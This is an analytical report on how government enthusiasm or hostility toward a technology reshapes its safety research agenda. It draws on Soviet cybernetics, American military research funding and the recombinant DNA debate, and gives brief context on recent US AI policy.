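# How political swings for and against a technology change its safety research

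## What a political swing is and how its effect on research can be measured

Governments fund much of the research into whether new technologies are dangerous, and they change their minds about those technologies. In the early 1950s, Soviet newspapers and reference books denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a reactionary pseudoscience. By 1961, the Communist Party had added cybernetics to its programme. The United States promoted nuclear power after the Second World War, lost much of its enthusiasm in the 1970s, and has since regained it.

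Changes like these affect how much of a technology gets built, but their effect on safety research is harder to predict. A government that takes up a technology may spend more on studying its dangers, to reassure people, or less, because raising concerns has come to seem disloyal. It may also spend the same amount on different questions, which is easy to miss.

A *political swing* is a marked change, for or against, in how a government or ruling movement officially regards a technology or the concern about its dangers. A law, a party programme, a new agency or a president's public statement can be a swing. A bad opinion poll is not official, so it does not count, though it may lead to a swing. Whether a change is marked is a judgement call, probably an unavoidable one. The *safety research agenda* is the set of questions about a technology's dangers that receive money, staff and official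 attention at a given time. These three usually move together, but a topic can keep its grants for years after ministers have stopped mentioning it.

### Condemning a technology and condemning the people who worry about it

A government can turn against a technology or against the people who say the technology is dangerous. These two kinds of hostility will probably push research in different directions, though they are easy to confuse.

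Soviet critics of the early 1950s attacked cybernetics itself, whereas American officials have recently promoted AI while attacking people who worry about its risks. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he put "AI opportunity" before "AI safety". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In September 2026, President Trump went further, calling the fear that AI will take over the world a hoax and likening it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

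The attacks also named specific targets. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described a memo then circulating in the White House about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and has ties to AI safety research. The memo blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among its founders. A political adviser from outside the White House wrote the memo, so it is weaker evidence of an official position than the president's own posts.

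If a government condemns a technology, money for building it should fall. Safety research could also fall, since there is less to study, or it could grow as officials look for evidence to justify their view. If a government condemns the people who worry about the technology, money for building it can keep rising while safety researchers lose grants, access or standing. Both kinds of hostility can exist at the same time. Curi and Caputo noted a growing populist backlash against AI in the same weeks that the president's allies were attacking AI's critics.

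### The cases

Five historical cases supply most of the evidence in the sections that follow.

| Case | Order of events | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cybernetics | Early 1950s: the press attacks it. 1955: a leading philosophy journal prints a defence. 1961: the party programme endorses it. | Condemnation, then state enthusiasm |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms), United States | 1974: biologists call for a pause in some experiments. 1976: the National Institutes of Health issues safety rules. From 1978: it loosens them. | Scientists' alarm, then promotion |
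| Nuclear power, United States | 1946: Congress creates the Atomic Energy Commission. Late 1960s and 1970s: opposition grows. From 2005: new federal support. | Promotion, then opposition, then promotion |
| Low-dose radiation, United States | Late 1990s: the Department of Energy starts a research programme. 2016: the programme ends. 2018: Congress orders a new one. | A safety question gains, loses and regains support |
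| Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), United States | 2000: President Clinton announces a national initiative. 2003: Congress passes a law that promotes the field and calls for study of its effects on society. | Promotion, in fear of opposition |

Only Soviet cybernetics clearly went from condemnation to state enthusiasm. With recombinant DNA, the scientists doing the work raised the alarm, and the American government never denounced the field. Nuclear power was in favour at first. Nanotechnology's backers were trying to prevent a backlash that had not yet happened, and the low-dose case is more about support for a single research question than about judgement of a technology. These cases therefore don't establish a general law about condemned technologies, but each shows one way politics can affect research.

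### Why attention moves

The best-known account of public attention is a five-stage cycle that the economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay on ecology. First, experts worry about a problem that the public has not noticed. Second, the public discovers it, with alarm and high hopes of a quick solution. Third, people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. Fourth, their interest declines. Fifth, another problem takes over, and attention to the first stays low and intermittent. The cycle does not depend on the problem getting better or worse, so if Downs is right, the public can lose interest in a safety question while the danger stays the same.

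Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in data. It recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished one of its own organisations, and sorted them by policy area. In almost every area, activity had a clear peak decade and then fell, but not all the way back. In five areas it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. The paper also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and government activity peaked a decade later in four more. This loosely fits the idea that officials follow the public. Decades are also a coarse measure for a swing that takes a year or two.

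The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the idea of a *policy image*, the way people understand and discuss a policy, to explain why a government's view of a subject stays fixed for a long time and then changes quickly. Cairney (2011) illustrates the idea with smoking in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on their theory. Governments restrict tobacco when they see it as a health matter and support the industry when they see it as an economic one, even though the facts about tobacco can be the same in both cases.

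A small circle of officials and interest groups can maintain one image of a subject for decades, partly by making the subject look too technical or too dull for anyone else. Outsiders end that control by taking a rival image to a different audience, such as a court, another congressional committee or the general public. On this account, nuclear power went through both phases. Post-war enthusiasts left the details to experts and friendly agencies, and from the late 1960s opponents, some of them nuclear scientists, carried their safety concerns into licensing hearings. This suggests that a new image also raises new questions for safety research, because people who see a reactor as a source of cheap electricity will want different studies from people who see it as a possible accident.

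Baumgartner and Jones were mostly explaining policy, but research can go missing without any decision to stop it. Sociologists use the term *undone science* for research that some group has asked for but no one funds or carries out. *Undone Science*, by Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), brings together four studies of it, one of them on chlorinated chemicals, a class that includes DDT and thousands of other substances. Regulators in the United States and Canada relied on *risk assessment*, research that estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and applied it to one chemical at a time. Critics answered that there were far too many chemicals for this ever to finish. They wanted the government to treat the whole class as suspect and industry to develop replacements. A spokesman for the chlorine industry replied that judging the chemicals as a class would turn nonsense into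 science. As this dispute shows, research is always "undone" in somebody's opinion, so any claim that politics suppressed a question has to include who was asking for it.

Another of the four studies is directly relevant to attacks against worriers. Joanna Kempner and her collaborators interviewed forty-one researchers at prestigious American universities about work they would not do. Formal bans were sometimes the reason, but more often the researchers avoided the work because they had seen a colleague get into trouble. Some who studied alcoholism wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, and said that political hostility to the idea limited what they could do. Frickel and colleagues conclude that a field's agenda can change even when its funding does not shift much. The interviews show that self-censorship happens, which budgets alone would not reveal, but they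 don't show how common it is, because Kempner chose her fields to show the range of such experiences.

### Safety share and composition

Budgets remain the easiest thing to count, and two quantities do most of the work. The *safety share* is spending on safety research divided by all research spending on the technology. *Composition* is how the safety budget is divided among different safety questions. An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a government swings in favour of some technology, and over the next few years its spending changes like this:

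| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All research on the technology | 100 | 400 |
| Safety research | 5 | 12 |
| Safety share | 5% | 3% |
| Safety research on accidents | 3 | 2 |
| Safety research on deliberate misuse | 2 | 10 |

Safety spending grew 2.4 times while total research spending quadrupled. A minister can truthfully say that safety spending more than doubled, and a critic can truthfully reply that it lost ground, since it would have had to reach 20 to keep its 5% share. Neither comparison shows that funding for people who study accidents fell by a third during the boom.

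Whether the falling share is bad news depends on the technology's hazards. If they form a short, fixed list, increasing safety research from 5 to 12 answers more questions about them, and the share hardly matters. If every new product brings new hazards, the share is the better guide. The share can also mislead by rising when safety research has not grown. If total research falls from 100 to 50 while safety research stays at 5, the share doubles to 10%.

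All of this assumes a correct count, and politics can affect the counting. Cairney gives the example of British unemployment figures, which covered people who were out of work and claiming benefit. From the 1980s the government tightened the rules on who could claim, so the figure could fall without anyone finding a job. *Narrowing* does the same to safety research by redefining a technology's danger so that fewer kinds of harm count as safety questions. *Relabelling* describes the same research in new words to fit what funders currently favour. A *promoting agency*, a public body whose task is to advance a technology, may also do the counting, and it has an obvious motive to count generously.

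An organisation's name is an especially poor guide to whether its staff have changed what they test. The American government's AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Peters and Hogwood found that governments replace their organisations all the time, especially after a burst of founding new ones. Only one of the four reasons they listed, a change in political priorities, is a swing. The others are that the problem has gone away, that the first design was a mistake, and that officials want to build on something that works.

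### Four tests for blaming politics

Suppose the safety share really did fall from 5% to 3% after a new government came in and mocked the people who worry about accidents. Four tests can help show whether the politics caused the fall, though none is decisive alone.

Timing is the first thing to check. If the share began falling two years before the election, the new government probably didn't start the decline. But effects can take years to appear, because research grants run for several years and legislatures set budgets in advance. Some take much longer. Baumgartner and Jones estimated that people took about twenty years to recognize the costs of nuclear power, by which time the policy was too far along to reverse easily. Allowing for such long delays makes it harder to identify the cause of a change, because other events in the meantime could also seem to explain it.

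Comparing the country with one that had no swing solves part of this problem. Suppose a neighbouring country worked on the same technology, but its politics stayed calm and its share fell from 5% to 4%. Then one percentage point of the two-point fall looks like a general trend, perhaps because the technology had matured and more money was going into products everywhere. Politics might explain the other point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two countries' shares would have changed by the same amount without the swing, and if the calm country wasn't copying its neighbour. When a few countries and companies dominate a technology, there may be no comparison that meets these conditions.

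A further check is whether the mix of research changed only on the targeted questions. In the invented example, the politicians mocked concern about accidents, accident research shrank, and misuse research grew fivefold, which suggests a political cause. Had both shrunk by the same proportion, an ordinary budget cut would be the simpler explanation. But research on a question also shrinks when somebody answers it, so we also need to know whether the accident researchers had answered their questions.

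The most convincing evidence that a political swing affected research is a reversal. If a later government drops the hostility and funding for accident research returns, coincidence could explain the pattern only if it had happened twice, in opposite directions. The absence of a reversal proves much less. Peters and Hogwood found that government activity does not fall back to its old level after a peak, because organisations outlive the enthusiasm that created them. Cuts could also be hard to undo, because researchers take other jobs and laboratories close, and a friendlier minister cannot bring them back in a single budget.

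## Soviet cybernetics: a condemned science returns without its social questions

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines, animals and societies all regulate themselves by comparing what is happening with what is supposed to happen and correcting the difference. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating off, and so does a person reaching for a pencil. Engineers call this process feedback. Wiener thought one mathematical theory of control and communication could cover all these cases.

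Wiener also thought the new machines could do enormous damage, and said so in an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, president of the UAW, the American car workers' union. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, quotes Wiener's forecast of a "factory without employees" and of "disastrous" unemployment, and points out that the mass unemployment did not follow. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers, Wiener predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory work would end abruptly. In the same book he criticised political control over what people may say and hear. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), he had both Stalin's Russia and Senator McCarthy's America in mind.

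A decade later, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described a different danger. If a country builds a machine to play war games, and the rules for winning don't quite match what the country wants, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its own survival. Wiener compared this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because it keeps following the order.

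All of these warnings are about machines that work, such as the broom and a factory that runs without employees. The distinction matters because the Soviet Union later funded a good deal of research on machines that fail.

### A campaign against a book few people had read

In January 1950, *Time* magazine put a computer in military uniform on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow newspaper *Literary Gazette*, replied in May with an article that mocked American "thinking machines" and the capitalists who hoped to replace workers and soldiers with obedient robots. He described Wiener as a fleshy old man who smoked cigars. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) traces everything Agapov knew about cybernetics to that one issue of *Time*. *How the USSR missed the IT revolution*, from the Russian science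 site T-invariant, says he never used the word "cybernetics".

Other writers took the article as an official signal, and libraries withdrew Wiener's book. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky, who had not read the book either, attacked cybernetics in a 1951 essay collection and again in *Literary Gazette* in 1952. Wiener had said that computers would devalue the human brain as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. He meant this as a criticism of a society that values people by what they can sell. Yaroshevsky took it as contempt for people and claimed that those who thought this way wanted to exterminate most of humanity.

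The philosophers' main attack came in 1953, when an author signing as "Materialist" published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" in *Questions of Philosophy*, a leading journal for ideological disputes. Materialist argued that cybernetics applied the principles of computing machines to nature and society while ignoring what makes living things and societies different. Critics accused cybernetics of what Soviet philosophy called "mechanicism", reducing life to machinery, and "idealism", treating something immaterial, such as information, as real. They also called it a sham science and, sometimes at the same time, an effective military weapon.

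In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". The entry, which Peters (2012) quotes at length in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, also accused cybernetics of trying to turn workers into "an extension of the machine" and to replace thinking people, who fight for their interests, with devices that don't.

This is close to what Wiener feared. The most hostile official text of the campaign therefore contained a safety question, but its editors used it only to accuse capitalist countries. They did not call for a study, and nobody had to find out whether Soviet factory workers would fare any better.

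### How cybernetics came back

Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, read Wiener's book in 1952 in the secret library of a Moscow design bureau, where he was studying military uses for computers. He decided that it was serious science and told Aleksei Lyapunov, a mathematician who had taught at his military academy. Lyapunov suggested that they write an article together, and Kitov drafted it in the secret library. The two then drove to the country house of Sergei Sobolev, deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, and asked him to add his name. Peters could not establish how much Sobolev wrote, but his name probably helped the article more than his writing did, because he had helped build the Soviet atomic bomb.

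Kitov and Lyapunov took the project to *Questions of Philosophy*, the journal that was about to print "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" The editors agreed to publish if the Communist Party gave permission. Peters suspects that the editors may have expected a refusal and preferred that it come from someone else. Officials in the party's science department listened, asked questions and concluded that the attitude to cybernetics would have to change, but gradually, and that the authors should first give some public talks.

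The two men spent 1953 and 1954 lecturing. A Warsaw journal printed six respectful "Dialogues on Cybernetics". In August 1955 *Questions of Philosophy* finally published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, followed directly by Ernest Kolman's "What Is Cybernetics?"

Kolman was an odd ally. He was a loyal Bolshevik philosopher who had long denounced unorthodox mathematicians, and he had also spent time in a Stalinist labour camp for deviating from the party line. In a 1954 lecture he had argued that there must be something in cybernetics, because capitalists would hardly pay for institutes, journals and international congresses just to spread nonsense when there were cheaper ways to make propaganda. His article gave cybernetics a respectable ancestry that included many Russian and Soviet names.

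The thaw after Stalin's death in March 1953 clearly made publication easier, but it may not have started the process. Nautilus attributes the return of cybernetics partly to his death, and adds that the first Soviet thermonuclear test, five months later, gave military scientists the standing to push back against ideologues. By Peters's dates, however, Kitov and Lyapunov first approached the journal in 1952, while Stalin was alive. The order of events is not certain, because the story rests largely on an interview that Kitov gave in 1996, more than forty years afterwards.

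### How the worker dropped out

The authors of the rehabilitation changed the subject while defending it, and they did this in two ways.

During the campaign against cybernetics, Soviet computer specialists began protecting themselves by describing everything in abstract technical language. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, gives many examples. Engineers replaced "computer memory" with "storage" and "information" with "data" to avoid implying that machines might think. When a publisher released a translation of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", a founding paper on how to measure information, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In a secret 1952 report, two leading figures in Soviet computing called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd" and then asked for more computers.

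Relabelling the work in safer words was a sensible defence, because ideologues had no objection to fast arithmetic, and even the harshest of them praised the computer as a technical achievement. But the safer words covered fewer questions, so the specialists, at least in public, also gave up using computers to study living things, economies and societies.

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov followed the same approach in 1955. They wrote of "the theory of feedback" instead of Wiener's feedback mechanism, and used the word "theory" six times in their definition of cybernetics alone. They brought back the comparison between brains and machines, but asked readers to take it from a "functional" point of view, not a philosophical one. Peters concludes that they removed the political force from Wiener's analogy but kept the mathematics.

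The other change, easy to miss because it looks like praise, was to present a problem Wiener had raised about automation as a problem of capitalism. On the last page, the authors credited him with a sharp critique of capitalist society and with the fear that robots would replace ordinary workers. They then wrote that automation under socialism would make human labour easier and more productive. A Soviet researcher who accepted this had nothing to investigate, because on this view the country had already solved the problem by changing who owned the factories.

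Sobolev and his co-authors quoted just one line of Wiener's, that information is neither matter nor energy and that materialism must accept this. They presented the whole line as a friendly suggestion to Marxists, whereas critics had used its first half as proof that cybernetics led to religion. Wiener's complaints about governments that control communication would have been much harder to present that way.

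None of this amounts to a ban, and the three authors may not have believed their own last page. They were trying to get a useful science past the censors, not to decide what anyone should study. In the United States, Wiener raised the social questions and took them to a trade union. In the Soviet Union, the people who had talked most about workers becoming parts of machines were the ideologues, and they lost interest when the party line changed. So the Soviet case is better evidence that a swing in favour of a technology can prevent a question from becoming a research topic than that it can end research already under way.

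### What the state paid for

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral who had been deputy defence minister in charge of radar. By then the official tone had changed completely from that of the 1954 dictionary, which called cybernetics a pseudoscience. *Cybernetics* (Shreyder, 1960), an American government translation of an article in a 1959 Soviet medical encyclopedia, blandly defines the subject as the science of the general laws of control.

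The Council was a promoting agency, in this report's terms. Berg edited a series of books titled *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, the first timed for the party congress of October 1961. The congress adopted a programme that named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". A year later Berg said that anyone who doubted the role of electronic machines in building the new society was a conservative who did not want to understand elementary truths.

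The Council began with eight sections: mathematics, engineering, economics, computers, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and a "special" section for military work. Of these, reliability theory most resembles safety research. It is the study of how often a machine made of imperfect parts will fail, and how many spare parts or cross-checks would reduce failures to an acceptable rate.

*Soviet Cybernetics Research* (Kassel 1971), a study that the RAND Corporation produced for the Pentagon's research agency, gives examples of this reliability work. In 1965 Soviet researchers worked out better ways to estimate how much standby equipment a system needs. In 1966 they designed relay circuits that could meet a given level of reliability even when individual components failed, and the Moscow Power Institute found a way to predict future breakdowns from the sequence of past ones. Soviet researchers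 also calculated the most economical lifetime for a product. This work was useful and makes power stations and aircraft safer, but it doesn't address the social questions raised by the factory without employees, which would remain even if the factory were perfectly reliable.

Kassel also read the Academy's annual reviews of its work in cybernetics for most of the 1960s and sorted the reported achievements under twelve headings. The national economy takes up about nine pages and reliability about one. There are also headings for programming languages, machine translation, biology and medicine, but none for the effects of automation on the people who work with it or lose their jobs to it.

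That is the best direct evidence that Wiener's questions had no place in the programme, but Kassel used only published Soviet sources and chose the headings himself. Sociologists or labour economists elsewhere could have studied the effects on workers without calling it cybernetics. There may also have been less to study. Under training, one of the twelve headings, Kassel reports that industry, agriculture and science needed ever more skilled people, and a government short of workers has an obvious reason, apart from ideology, not to worry about replacing them. But Wiener's concern that automation would make ordinary skills worthless applies even when workers are scarce.

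Wiener's concern about literal goals seems to have fared no better. Soviet mathematicians were very good at optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system so that it does as well as possible by some stated measure. The theory takes the measure as given, whereas Wiener was asking what happens if it is wrong. American control engineers mostly took it as given too, so this gap shouldn't be blamed on Soviet politics.

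### The human operator

One group of Soviet researchers, the engineering psychologists, did study people and machines together. Their field examines how quickly a person can read a dial, how many signals a person can follow at once, and what mistakes people make when tired or rushed, so that designers can arrange the controls accordingly. *Engineering Psychology in the Cultural Context of the Soviet Science* (Konnov, 2022) follows the Soviet version of the field through the career of Boris Lomov, whose book *Man and Technology* appeared in 1966.

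The field started in the United States in the 1940s, with weapons that a human operator and an automatic system controlled jointly. These weapons were so fast that small psychological differences, such as a slightly slower reaction, began to affect whether the weapons worked. Soviet researchers had the same problem for the same reason. According to *A Brief History of Post-War Soviet Engineering Psychology and Ergonomics in Persons*, their discipline grew out of the design of guided weapons. Lomov co-wrote an article on military engineering psychology in 1965 and two years later contributed to a chapter on psychology in one of Berg's volumes.

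Lomov wanted to do more than help the military. His model was Alphonse Chapanis, an American who had tried to take engineering psychology into as many industries as possible. Konnov finds that this was difficult to copy in the Soviet Union, where the field had leaned towards practical applications but ended up in the Academy's Institute of Psychology.

This was research about people, and it surely prevented some accidents, but the weapons designers had chosen which people to study. The state had a reason to study operators, because an operator who reacts too slowly can make a missile miss. It didn't have that reason to study workers whose jobs had disappeared, since they could no longer affect the machine.

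### Shelter under an approved name

The swing in favour of cybernetics also rescued research that had nothing to do with Wiener's warnings. Soviet geneticists had been in trouble since 1948, when the agronomist Trofim Lysenko denounced genetics as a reactionary Western doctrine in a speech Stalin had edited. After cybernetics became respectable, geneticists could describe heredity as the storage and transmission of information and call their subject "biological cybernetics". Baltic Worlds lists other groups that also adopted the label. Structural linguists, who study language as a system of formal relations, became cybernetic linguists. Physiologists who disagreed with the official school of Ivan Pavlov turned to "physiological cybernetics", and mathematical economists to "economic cybernetics".

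This was relabelling at its most benign, because an approved word let geneticists ask for money for real research they had wanted to do for years. Genetics differed most clearly from the study of automation's effects on workers in that it already had a group of scientists with a suppressed subject to return to, and they adopted the label as soon as it was available. As far as anyone has shown, no comparable group was waiting to study how computers would affect Soviet labour.

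The label "cybernetics" soon covered so much that it meant little. In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev, a supporter of cybernetics, complained that it was turning into a "science of sciences" with no subject of its own. By 1967 the Council had sections for transport, chemistry and justice. When the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky put a letter in the wrong envelope, he jokingly called it "a complete cybernetics".

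Kassel counted more than 60 institutes that worked wholly or partly on cybernetics, and the Academy treated the subject as one of the four main divisions of all science. Some of this growth was new research, but some was old research under a new name. No budgets separate the two, so the effect of the political swing is hard to measure. The share of Soviet cybernetics devoted to safety cannot be calculated either, because the evidence on the field's composition consists of lists of topics, not spending figures.

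Society returned as a major subject of Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s. Gerovitch (2002) argues in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that the field became a movement for reform in science and in the country at large. Economists proposed to link computer centres across the Soviet Union and use them to plan the whole economy. Officials delayed the scheme until it failed, because it threatened their control over decisions. The topics that the 1955 authors had avoided thus came back as things for computers to improve, without the question of whether computers might make them worse.

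### How much the campaign explains

There are good reasons to doubt parts of the story so far, in which ideologues attack a science, scientists drop its social questions in self-defence, and the narrower version wins state support.

Peters finds nothing especially anti-cybernetic about the Soviet campaign against cybernetics, and thinks the main motive was hostility to the United States. There is no direct evidence that Stalin took part. Soviet writers attacked quantum mechanics, relativity and an American theory of chemical bonds in similar terms, and some philosophers seem to have denounced cybernetics out of duty and without much energy. If critics objected to cybernetics mainly because it was American, they did not set out to suppress its social questions.

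Soviet officials had condemned cybernetics for being American, so its defenders needed to make it look universal, and mathematics is the easiest part of any science to present that way. Wiener's opinions about workers and governments were much harder to separate from the United States, where he had formed them, so the defenders turned them into criticism of that country.

Military computing is harder to fit into this story because it grew throughout the campaign. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the Soviet government secretly ordered work on two large computers. The Academy's computer institute had about 60 people when it opened in 1948. By April 1952, at the height of the press attacks, one of its laboratories alone had almost 150. The ministry's machine, the Strela, was used for nuclear physics and missile trajectories from 1953. T-invariant argues that the attacks did not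 affect particular technical projects but did hold back attempts to think about where computing might lead. If so, the hostility changed the mix of research without reducing the total.

The military also limited civilian access to computers. The Academy opened a supposedly civilian computing centre in 1955. A commission of defence researchers recommended that at least 20 percent of the centre's machine time go to unclassified problems, but the researchers largely ignored their own recommendation and quarrelled among themselves over the hours. The cosmonaut Georgy Grechko, who worked there, remembered nuclear scientists using the machine by day and rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes left for astronomers. Gerovitch thinks secrecy kept out civilian users even more effectively than ideology did.

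In 1954 two of his engineers, Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin, who had read Wiener's book in their Moscow laboratory, argued for wider uses of computers. Matiukhin proposed using them for economic planning, and said a socialist country should go further with this than American business had. Nobody seems to have punished them. By the end of 1957 Kartsev was designing a computer for military radar and Matiukhin had joined an air defence project, and both stayed in military computing. They seem to have moved there because that was where the computers were, rather than because of the press campaign.

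Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, argues that money mattered more than freedom to the success of Soviet science, as both Gerovitch and Peters report. Physicists and chemists did work under Stalin that later won Nobel Prizes, because the state funded it generously. The looser politics of the Khrushchev years did not obviously produce anything better. Another historian, David Holloway, gives more credit to freedom, and describes the closed defence laboratories as islands where scientists could talk openly.

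Graham's argument is about the quality of Soviet science, but it fits rather well with the evidence on which topics that science covered. Reliability theory and engineering psychology had customers willing to pay for them, while research on how automation affected workers had none. The ideologues, first as opponents of cybernetics and then as supporters, provided a reason why nobody needed to fund that research. It is impossible to say how much that reason mattered, because the military would probably have taken most of the computers anyway.

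These accounts also rely heavily on one historian's research. Gerovitch wrote the article, the book, and the essays in Baltic Worlds and Nautilus, and Peters builds on his work. The archival work is careful, but a historian with different interests might have looked harder for Soviet studies of automated workplaces.

### The end of an American laboratory

American cybernetics lost one of its main centers in the 1970s, although there was no campaign against the field itself. The political swing was against military research funding, on which cybernetics depended. Opposition to the Vietnam War had made this funding very unpopular on university campuses. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research unless it had a direct and obvious bearing on a particular military task. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, wanted civilian agencies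 to take over basic research.

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, had run the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois since 1958, largely on Navy and Air Force grants. His group studied perception, self-organisation and the way observers affect the systems they describe. The work on observers led him to ask what responsibility scientists have for their own descriptions, a question much closer to Wiener's social concerns than most military research was. The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s, and people often blame the amendment.

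The timing fits only loosely. The strict rule applied for a single budget year, and in 1970 Congress replaced it with a weaker one that let the Secretary of Defense approve research with a potential military use. The laboratory lasted several more years. Grants already running could explain some of that delay, but the weaker rule should also have made new ones easier to get.

A comparison with AI research also counts against the amendment. The big AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford depended on Pentagon money too, and they kept much of it, increasingly for projects with a stated military purpose. Their researchers could describe a speech-recognition program or a robot as something a commander might one day want, which was harder to do for research on the role of the observer. The amendment therefore favoured people who could relabel their work, but it didn't end military support for research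 on thinking machines.

Von Foerster had other problems at the same time. Civilian agencies did not replace as much of the lost money as Mansfield had hoped. Cybernetics had been out of fashion in Western universities since about 1964, by Peters's reckoning, so a new sponsor would have had to back an unpopular field. Von Foerster also retired in 1976, and laboratories that depend so heavily on one person often close when that person leaves, whatever Congress does. The amendment probably took away his easiest source of money at a bad time, but the evidence does not support blaming it for much more.

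## Recombinant DNA: the hazard is narrowed until experiments can settle it

Soviet scientists dropped Wiener's social questions to win approval for a condemned field. In the 1970s, American molecular biologists also narrowed the questions they asked about their own work, but no government had condemned them. They had raised the alarm themselves, and they set some questions aside partly because they hoped to answer the others quickly.

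Their technique, recombinant DNA or gene splicing, moves genes from one species to another. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A scientist uses a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, to open a loop and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so a piece of frog DNA can join the open loop and close it. The scientist then puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. The new DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of what the bacterium already has, so, as Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the result is not half frog.

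A thousandth could still matter if it came from a dangerous virus. Biologists wanted to use *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium they knew best, which lives in the human gut.

### Scientists stop their own experiments

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Time's *Doomsday* later described the feared result as a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in the gut. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment indefinitely.

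Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in people. Several million people had received early polio vaccine that contained the virus. At a meeting in January 1973, scientists found no sign that cancer rates had changed among them, but the search had not been thorough.

Many gene splicers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) credits microbiologists with alerting them to the danger. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s. Biologists generally believed that K-12 had become too adapted to the laboratory to survive outside it. The microbiologists worried that it might survive in a person's intestines long enough to pass the genes spliced into it to tougher strains there.

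By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had made splicing much easier. Scientists who heard about their work at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In a letter published in July 1974, his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety rules, and called for an international meeting.

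### What Asilomar left out

About 150 scientists came to that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing until it was over. David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of gene splicing in weapons. The first was excluded, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, because it raised ethical and political issues that could obscure the technical discussion of biological hazards.

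The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wrote about who should decide how people use genetic techniques. When one of them asked him about the risks of mixing animal and bacterial DNA, Signer offered to discuss eugenics and the control of research, and they did not invite him. On the third day, an open letter from the activist group Science for the People asked for public participation in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

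There were decent reasons for keeping the agenda short. The scientists had three and a half days, and most of them knew much more about plasmids than about eugenics or war. Fears of biological weapons were also easing, as Peterson notes, because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress on banning them. In fact, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons programme, and later used gene splicing in it. A few more hours of discussion in California would hardly have uncovered that, but if the scientists had discussed weapons, they might have asked somebody to keep studying them.

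Participants at the conference nearly failed to settle even the short agenda. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975, so he was not a neutral observer. Specialists in each branch of biology suspected that outsiders would restrict their research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one panel had proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how an injured laboratory worker could sue, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists determined to finish the job themselves.

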